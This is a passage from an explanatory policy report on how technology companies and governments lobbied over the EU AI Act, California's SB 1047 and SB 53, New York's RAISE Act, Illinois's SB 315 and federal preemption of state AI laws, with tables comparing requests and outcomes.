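| General-purpose models not high-risk by default | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Granted, but with separate duties |
| Duties only where someone puts a model to a high-risk use | Google, Microsoft, Aleph Alpha | Refused |
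| No compulsory review by independent experts | Microsoft | Granted; developers may use their own testers |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused; developers publish a summary |
| Transparency rules for images, audio and video, but not text | Microsoft | Refused; the rules include text and chatbots |
| Reporting on energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Microsoft | Partly granted; developers document energy use |
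| Companies judge whether their own system is high-risk, without notifying anyone | Microsoft | Partly granted; they judge, but must register the system |

The companies were most successful at avoiding the high-risk category and outside checks, and least successful on copyright, where publishers and record companies lobbied against them.

The last request in the table affected the largest number of businesses. Uber, for instance, had objected that the draft treated all AI used in employment as high-risk. The Parliament first added a way for companies to opt out, and the Commission then proposed a "filter", a set of conditions that would exempt a system on the high-risk list from the rules. More than a hundred civil society organisations protested that a company could decide whether the law applied to it. The Parliament's own lawyers warned that the filter left producers a lot of room to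 decide for themselves. The negotiators still agreed to the filter in principle, with some changes.

### The standards committees

The Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate and robust but does not specify how accurate. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards that fill in such details. A system that meets a standard officially published by the EU is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. A company can comply in another way, but it must then prove that its method is good enough.

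Most members of these committees are experts sent by national standards bodies, and their employers usually pay for their time. One participant in technology standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that the work takes hours every week, which most campaign groups cannot spare, while large companies have whole teams for it. A company might have one employee in a group and six or seven paid consultants, who do not have to disclose their clients. The participant expected the AI standards to be nowhere near "the spirit of the act". This is one person's account and does not include membership figures for the AI committee.

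It is too early to test the prediction. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the high-risk standards by April 2025. The committees missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. When the service updated the briefing in October 2026, only one standard had appeared, on quality management. Companies that wanted the rules to start later had little reason to hurry, but standards for a new technology take a long time to write even when everyone is trying to finish them.

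### The code of practice

The Act left the details of its rules for general-purpose models to a code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, taking comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that the large developers used their privileged position in this process to weaken the text. In a confidential paper in early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation.

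The drafts differ most clearly in how they treat discrimination. The early ones required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. The final code names four risks that all these developers must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide which of those matter.

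The AI Accountability Lab says the changes diluted protection for human rights at each stage until it became optional. A legal argument for the changes is that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models, and discrimination does not fit that definition because a crude hiring program can discriminate as much as GPT-4 can.

Like the companies, the American government was pressing the EU for weaker rules. In March 2025, lawmakers who had helped shape the Act warned that the EU might weaken it in response to pressure from both (Meyer, 2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). The US Mission to the EU then sent the Commission a letter opposing the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Discrimination had already been removed from the compulsory list, so the letter cannot explain that change, although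 earlier American pressure might.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the final code. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance by other means. Meta's refusal suggests that the final code still required more than the company wanted to accept, even after the drafts had been softened.

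### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The Commission ruled out a pause, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify parts of the Act and delay its rules for high-risk AI systems.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) traces the proposals to the demands of large technology companies, which it says had help from the Trump administration. The two groups call the plans an "unprecedented attack" on digital rights, as quoted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*. The official explanation, given in the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Omnibus, is that delays in the standards and the national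 authorities made compliance harder than expected. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU also cites Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness and a campaign by EU leaders to cut red tape.

The standards were late, and companies had also asked for a delay. The changes that the Parliament and Council made before they adopted the law in June 2026 help separate the two causes.

EU lawmakers accepted the delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission had wanted the rules to start when the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final law uses those dates even if the standards are ready sooner. This gives companies 16 more months for stand-alone systems and 12 more for systems built into products.

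On other points, the Parliament and Council gave companies less than the Commission had offered. The Commission had proposed giving providers of existing systems that generate content until February 2027 to mark their output as artificial, but SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final deadline was 2 December 2026. The Commission had also proposed that companies should no longer have to register systems they had exempted from the high-risk rules. Microsoft had requested a very similar change in 2023. The Parliament and Council kept the register and only shortened the form. They also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

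The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. If OpenAI, Google and Meta had dictated the Omnibus, they would probably have changed those duties first. Delaying the high-risk rules helps these companies, since they and their customers sell high-risk systems, but it also helps European banks, hospitals and manufacturers.

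The law also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope, so AI safety requirements for machines will come through separate rules. The stated reason is that the two sets of rules might overlap, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. European manufacturers will probably be among those who benefit most. They also have good access to the Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, appointed the chairman of Siemens as special envoy for industrial AI. The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* reports that centre-left members of the Parliament and watchdog groups criticised the appointment. The influence of European industry therefore seems to explain the final Omnibus at least as well as that of Silicon Valley or Washington.

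Few people were satisfied with the simplification of the AI Act. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the Greens and the Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while liberal and right-wing groups thought the simplification too timid. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, also finds it too timid. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU only bought itself time.

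### What applies in December 2026

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency about chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of output by generators already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
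| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The order in which the rules apply is nearly the reverse of what the Commission planned in 2021. Its proposal centred on high-risk uses, but a company can still sell a hiring system in Europe without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. General-purpose models were not in the proposal, and their developers tried to stay out of the law throughout 2022 and 2023. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the EU has been able to enforce its rules against these developers since August 2026.

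## How did state AI safety bills change before they became law?

Changes to American state bills are better documented than changes to the European Union's AI Act. Every version of a bill is public, and California committee staff also publish analyses that list amendments and quote letters from both sides, so researchers can often compare a company's request with the next draft. Four bills dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's governor vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. California's SB 53 (the successor to SB 1047), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all became law.

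### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, summarises what SB 1047 required. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer then had to assess whether the model could help cause mass casualties or similar harm, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would check compliance. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or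 30 percent for a repeat offence.

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill, but would if legislators accepted all its amendments. Its main request was that the state not enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. Instead, each company would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but would decide what it contained. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic argued that officials would probably choose the wrong standards, because even its own leaders, after months of work on a safety policy, had found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

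In August, the committee removed the Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator, from the bill and replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. Anthropic had asked for both changes. The amendments also removed most of the state's power to sue before harm occurred and made the quality of a company's protocol a factor in deciding its liability, as Anthropic had proposed. Wiener said, "I believe we've addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic" and others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

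Legislators refused several other requests. The bill still gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, although Anthropic wanted 15 days, and it kept the checks on computing customers. It moved some of the abolished division's powers to an existing state agency, which would house a new Board of Frontier Models. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom in a second letter, on 21 August, that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The company thought the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks but wasn't certain.

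The other large companies remained opposed. CalMatters reported that OpenAI preferred that Congress regulate AI safety. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta objected especially to holding the developer of an open model responsible for what other people did with it, and it remained opposed even though Wiener had already made changes for open-source developers.

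Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply with the bill, said the decision was hard but he thought California should probably pass it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. The state Senate approved the final version 29 to 9.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins its argument by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it for something risky.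 He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted a law based more firmly on evidence.

The technology industry had campaigned intensely against the bill, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Trade associations had also argued that small models could be dangerous. The overlap with the governor's reasoning suggests that their case reached him, but it doesn't show that lobbying caused the veto. Some academics and Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill, and the governor could have seen a risk to the state's largest industry without being lobbied.

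### What the experts recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Although Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, the group's final report, in June 2025, recommended more than most companies wanted. The group called for companies to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and for stronger whistleblower protections. It also described independent risk assessment as "essential", because developers alone could not fully understand the dangers of their models.

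Wiener turned many of these recommendations into SB 53, which was much narrower than SB 1047. The new bill did not ban the release of dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut them down. The veto and the working group's emphasis on transparency explain these omissions at least as well as lobbying does. But the 2025 bill also gave Anthropic several things that legislators had refused it in 2024.

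| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| No new regulator for frontier models | Partly granted | Granted |
| Companies decide what their safety plans contain | Partly granted | Granted |
| No checks on computing customers | Refused | Granted |
| 15 days to report an incident | Refused | Granted |
| Whistleblower rules cover employees, not contractors | Refused | Granted |
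| A poor safety plan increases liability after a catastrophe | Granted | Absent |

The last row is the only one in which Anthropic had asked for more pressure on companies. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic called incentives beyond transparency essential, because without them a company could publish a very weak plan and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 fines large developers that break their own plans but does not penalise them for writing weak ones. Anthropic still endorsed it, possibly because it had concluded after the veto that a transparency law was the most it could get.

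### Two months of changes to SB 53

In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made SB 53 stricter. The amendments in its analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), required annual outside audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million for the worst repeat violations. They also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. To spare start-ups, the committee exempted developers with annual revenue below $100 million, a figure it took from a transparency proposal Anthropic had published that month.

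By 5 September, legislators had removed much of this. The committee's second analysis lists 13 ways in which they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including dropping the audits. They also cut the maximum fine to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million.

Several changes closely match requests in a letter that the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations had sent about the July text. The groups had objected to letting the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered, and the September version instead required a state department to make recommendations to the legislature. It also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, which the groups had opposed. It let developers use their existing model cards, the documents they publish with a new model, instead of writing separate transparency reports, as the groups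 had requested.

Changes to the definition of catastrophic risk matched the trade groups' requests even more closely. The groups had called it contradictory to cover harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and legislators kept only "single incident". The groups had also suggested six exclusions, and the September text included three of them: publicly available information, the federal government's lawful activities, and harm to which a model had not materially contributed. The other three, blackmail, theft by deception and cyberattacks, stayed in the definition.

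Other changes are harder to trace to anyone. The trade groups' July letter does not mention audits because it was about a version of the bill that did not require them. Some people who commented on the working group's draft report had warned that there were too few qualified AI auditors. That is a practical reason for delay, and also a useful argument for a company that does not want an audit. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million went against both the trade groups' stated position and the working group's advice. The trade groups wanted the law to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with a small organisation. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on size.

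That position was not entirely consistent. In a single letter, the Chamber of Progress, another technology association, complained that SB 53 might miss risky small models and that it would burden start-ups. The association also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that registered support for the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta registered no position, although Google and Meta belonged to associations that objected, and OpenAI had already taken its concerns to Newsom. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet still wanted amendments, including 60 days to correct a violation before paying a fine. The final bill included neither this nor the 30-day grace period for minor first violations that had been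 in the July amendments. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, removed both provisions before the vote. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores said that existing labour law already covered most or all of the whistleblower section, which is a plausible reason to remove it. MultiState gives no reason for removing the audits.

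The version that passed was still much stricter than SB 53. It banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that NetChoice, a trade association, and the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, had lobbied legislators against the bill without success. The two groups then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul.

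A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators later amend it. In December, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The American Prospect reports that Tech:NYC, an industry association, had recently told the *New York Times* that it wanted the bill to look more like the California law. Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had both held fundraisers for Hochul. Supporters of the RAISE Act had also held fundraisers for her, so the donations are a poor explanation for her choice.

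The sponsors got some of their text restored in ten days of negotiations, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. Legislators enacted the agreed changes in 2026.

| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, final | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Models above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $500 million | Same as New York's final law |
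| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed, with a risk assessment | Allowed, with a risk assessment |
| In force | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

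The change in threshold matters most for well-funded companies with few sales and, as Route Fifty points out, for Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenue. The original act could have covered both, but the final act exempts them from the main duties until their sales grow. Any developer of a frontier model must still publish a basic report about it.

The sponsors also fought over individual words. Hochul's proposal would have required a company to explain how it "approaches" various risks, while the final law requires it to explain in "detail" how it "handles" them. Companies must report an incident when they reasonably believe one has occurred. New York also created a developer-funded office to oversee the law, which California has not done. Gounardes presented the result as a victory over "tech and venture capital trying to literally write their own AI safety laws". Tech:NYC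 (2025) also welcomed the result, thanking Hochul for giving companies clearer expectations by largely aligning the act with California's law.

Consistency between states is useful, and a governor could want it without anyone's encouragement. But copying also carried earlier industry influence from one state to another. California legislators had cut SB 53's fines and dropped its audits after companies objected, and Hochul then offered the result to New York as a finished model. A company that helps shape the first law of its kind may therefore get much of the benefit in other states without arguing its case again.

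### Why Illinois could go further

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Like the earlier state laws, it requires large developers to publish safety plans, and it gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents. It also adds a new requirement that those with revenue above $500 million hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin in January 2028, two years before the audits that California dropped would have started. The fines are the same as in New York.

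Legislators in California and New York had given up on requiring audits, but SB 315, the Illinois bill that required them, passed the state House unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes. One reason is that the rest of the bill required little new work from companies, because every large developer already had to obey California's law and was preparing for New York's. Opponents could no longer claim that safety plans and incident reports were untested. Audits were the only large new burden, and companies had 18 months to prepare for them.

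The audits are also limited. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan. A company with a weak plan could pass. But a company can no longer promise expensive tests and then quietly skip them unless it also misleads the auditor.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability, vague standards and the effect on open-source work, according to Particle News. Google's and Meta's views are less clear. OpenAI hoped other states would pass similar laws so that it could follow one set of rules. AnIntent, a technology site, reports that OpenAI had earlier backed a different Illinois bill, which would have protected AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. A company could reasonably want both bills, because an audit is a predictable expense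 and a lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt even a large developer.

Anthropic says it was the first AI developer to support SB 315. In 2024 it had argued that a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract people dealing with an incident than to help them. SB 315 has the same deadline, so Anthropic's support suggests that this objection was never decisive.

The companies' support probably made a unanimous vote easier, but the audits were not their idea. SB 1047 had included them, the California working group had recommended independent assessment, and Bores had put them in his first draft. Illinois legislators also had a reason not to wait for Congress, which had passed no comparable law. According to Dougherty (2026), the legislators estimated that California, New York and Illinois together made up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Few developers could stay out of all three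 states.

### How strong is the evidence?

The table shows how strong the evidence is that industry caused each main change. The evidence is strong where someone in the industry made a documented request and matching text followed. It is medium where officials attributed the change to unnamed opponents, or where a request matches the change but another explanation is about as good. It is weak where only the timing suggests industry influence, or where another explanation is clearly better. Even where the evidence is strong, legislators might have made the change anyway.

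| Bill | Provision | Outcome | Evidence that industry caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Separate regulator for frontier models | Dropped | Strong |
| SB 1047 | Criminal penalties for perjury | Dropped | Strong |
| SB 1047 | 72-hour reports, checks on computing customers | Kept | None; Anthropic had asked for changes |
| SB 53 | Ban on dangerous releases, from SB 1047 | Dropped | Medium; the veto and expert advice also explain it |
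| SB 53 | Exemption below $100 million in revenue | Added | Strong |
| SB 53 | Increase of that exemption to $500 million | Added | Medium |
| SB 53 | Attorney general's power to change who is covered | Dropped | Strong |
| SB 53 | Whistleblower protection for contractors | Dropped | Strong |
| SB 53 | Audits from 2030, fines up to $10 million | Dropped | Medium |
| SB 53 | Published safety plans | Kept | Weak; experts recommended them and several companies already had them |
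| RAISE Act | Whistleblower protection | Dropped before passage | Weak; the sponsor cited existing law |
| RAISE Act | Audits | Dropped before passage | Weak |
| RAISE Act | Ban on dangerous releases, higher fines | Dropped | Strong, though consistency with California also explains it |
| RAISE Act | 72-hour reports | Kept | None; legislators insisted on them |
| RAISE Act | Oversight office that developers pay for | Added | None |
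| SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Added | Weak; two developers agreed, trade groups objected |

The evidence of industry influence tends to be strongest for technical changes, such as who counts as a whistleblower, because companies put these requests in writing and specific wording is easy to recognise in a later draft. Decisions about the size of a fine, or whether to have audits at all, probably depend more on private conversations. A medium grade may therefore be due more to a lack of documents than to limited influence.

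### Changes for the better

In 2024 Anthropic noticed that SB 1047 could be read as barring outsiders from testing a model until it had already been tested, a result nobody would have wanted. Anthropic was well placed to spot the problem because it runs such tests. There was also a case for leaving detailed standards out of the law while the science of testing was still new.

Some of the trade groups' requests even brought SB 53 closer to the advice of the working group, which had recommended concentrating on dangers that a model adds to those of existing technology, such as search engines. Excluding information that anyone can already find follows that recommendation. There is also a reason to keep detailed risk assessments of unreleased models confidential, since a public list of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. The state still receives a summary of these assessments.

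The public benefit of the change to incident reports is less clear. The July version of SB 53 would have required developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, but the final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign government or criminal group stole one of the world's most powerful models, that provision would not require the developer to tell California until someone was hurt or killed. The July wording also covered trivial cases of unauthorised access, such as an employee opening the wrong file, but legislators could have excluded those cases and still required developers to report all thefts.

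The lower fines are also hard to defend on safety grounds. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing to train a model could have faced a fine of up to $100 million for a first offence. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. A company could easily save more than that by skipping a safety test, so the law relies heavily on embarrassment and the possibility of several fines at once to deter violations.

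Wiener's best defence of these concessions is that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, took effect. Only one frontier developer publicly supported it, and the trade associations objected. If a stricter version would also have been vetoed, the concessions gave Californians the first legally required safety reports from AI developers. Newsom never said publicly which version he would have vetoed, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 13 changes were necessary. Audits may have been politically feasible, since Illinois adopted them ten months later with almost no votes against. By then, however, companies had begun operating under California's law, and their models had become considerably more capable.

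## Who wanted to stop American states from regulating AI?

Frontier AI developers have to obey laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Congress can override those laws by passing a statute that says so, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. A court can also set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one.

The effect of preempting state AI laws depends on what replaces them. Suppose one state gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and the other 49 have no deadline. If Congress bans state AI laws without replacing them, developers have no deadline anywhere. If it sets a national deadline of 15 days and forbids stricter ones (a ceiling), developers get more time in one state and a new duty in the other 49. If it sets the same deadline but allows stricter ones (a floor), the 49 states get the 15-day deadline and the first state keeps its 72 hours.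 An executive who asks for "one national rule" could want either of the first two outcomes, which would affect the public very differently.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes, but every clause has to concern money. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal funds. Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025) reports that Cruz first wanted to bar states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband programme. A later version put much less money at risk.

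Several companies wanted a similar measure. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for relief from state laws that March, though OpenAI's request was much narrower. In June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the moratorium. Amodei opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times*, calling it too blunt, and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

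The opposition included much of the Republican party. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to drop the clause, according to Insurance Journal's *Senate Debates Whether to Adopt Revised State AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, backed a compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and let states protect children online and artists' voices and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned it a day later and proposed deleting the clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on 1 July.

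The moratorium's breadth hurt it most. Companies worried mainly about a few bills on frontier models and automated decisions, but the moratorium also threatened laws that almost nobody wanted to repeal. Tennessee had banned unauthorised AI imitations of musicians, and Texas had banned the use of AI to make child pornography or to encourage self-harm. Musicians and child safety groups would probably have ignored a narrower moratorium.

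The governors were also unusually effective opponents. Unlike the scattered public in Olson's theory, they were few and knew each other, and each stood to lose power and money. They could also tell Republican senators that opposing the moratorium was the conservative position.

The final tally overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to delete the clause. Once Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium was going to lose, and senators had little reason to go on record supporting an unpopular measure. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) notes that members of both parties later proposed their own AI safety rules that year.

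### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the House tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so it can carry measures that would fail alone. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. The House leaders could not agree on a text that enough members would accept, and in early December they left preemption out.

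Trump then acted without Congress, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) on 11 December. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose some of the money from the broadband programme that Cruz had wanted to use. Other agencies were to consider making their grants conditional on states promising not to enforce such laws.

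An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, so it cannot cancel a state law. To block one, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution, for instance by regulating commerce in other states, or that it conflicts with an existing federal rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has consistently argued this. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

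The order said that the administration's proposal to Congress should not preempt state laws on child safety, data centres or government purchasing. That was a sensible lesson to draw from the moratorium. The exceptions apply only to the proposal, not to the task force's lawsuits.

Lawsuits probably sped up Colorado's retreat from its 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems, but the retreat had already begun. Governor Jared Polis asked for changes when he signed the Act, and legislators later postponed it once. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court ruled, legislators replaced the Act with a weaker law based mainly on notices to the public, which Polis signed in May 2026. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

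### David Sacks in the White House

The executive order gave Sacks, as the president's special adviser for AI and crypto, a formal role in almost all of this work. Officials had to consult him about which state laws to challenge, which to call onerous and which grants to make conditional. He and the president's science adviser were also to write the proposal for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. The White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in the framework it published in March 2026.

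The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses Sacks in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit while holding extensive investments in AI and crypto. In November 2025 the *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI.

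Federal law normally forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House can waive the rule. It gave Sacks waivers for crypto and AI in 2025, saying he had sold or was selling most of the relevant holdings and that the rest were unlikely to affect his judgement. Sacks rejected the newspaper's account. His spokeswoman said that the story of a conflict of interest was false, that he had followed the ethics rules, and that government service had cost him money.

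The waivers made it legal for Sacks to do the job but did not remove his conflict of interest. An investor with hundreds of stakes in technology companies can expect to gain if states regulate AI less, even if no single company gains much. It is harder to show that these investments changed the policy. The House had passed its moratorium months before the order, Cruz and Trump wanted preemption too, and many conservatives without AI investments dislike regulation. Sacks probably affected the campaign's details and persistence more than its basic direction.

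He has since left that post and is no longer in charge of AI policy. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI in September 2026, when he said that fears about the technology were "becoming a panic." According to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, Susie Wiles coordinated the administration's AI policy for eight months while she was Trump's chief of staff. In *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, Gold (2026) wrote about the appointment of another adviser that September.

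### The case for one national rule

A frontier model is the same product in every state. If California makes a developer change how it trains a model, people in Ohio get the changed model too, although they cannot vote for California's legislators. This would be a good reason for Congress to decide how companies develop AI even if compliance cost nothing. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, contrasts rules on how models are developed with a school district's policy on when teachers may use AI, which affects only that community. On this view, the federal government should regulate development and the states should regulate use.

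National security is another argument against state regulation. Federal agencies have classified information about cyberattacks and biological weapons that state offices lack, so they can better judge whether a model would help an attacker. The executive order also says that the United States is in a race with its adversaries and that companies cannot win it under cumbersome rules.

The order's best-known argument, that companies face "50 different regulatory regimes", is weaker for frontier models. Only three states have passed broad safety laws for them, and New York copied most of its law from California. A developer that reports every incident within the shortest deadline will meet all three states' deadlines. Start-ups, which the order says suffer most, are exempt from the main duties. The hundreds of state bills that OpenAI complained about in 2025 were proposals, and most proposals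 never become law.

The argument is stronger for other kinds of AI law. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, so it covers open-source projects and start-ups as well as OpenAI. A small company selling software for hiring or health care may also face laws that differ significantly between states, and it does not have billions of dollars in sales to cover the cost of lawyers.

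### The case for state law

States can try different rules and copy what works. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares several state bills up to June 2026. It finds that the strictest bills failed and that modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did, became law. This is somewhat reassuring for people who fear that states will cripple the industry, but less so for those who count on states to resist its influence.

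States have also acted faster than Congress. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by early December Congress had still not passed a comparable law. A ban on state action during those years would have left developers with no American safety law.

Finally, state laws can protect the public if the industry captures the federal government. Suppose, hypothetically, that the industry has a 90 percent chance of defeating a safety bill in any one legislature. If only Congress may act, the bill has a 10 percent chance of passing. If ten large states may act and they decide independently, the chance that at least one passes it is about 65 percent. One state's law would matter nationally, because developers seldom build a separate model for one state. In practice states copy each other, as New York did, so the real protection is smaller than in this example.

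### The Great American AI Act

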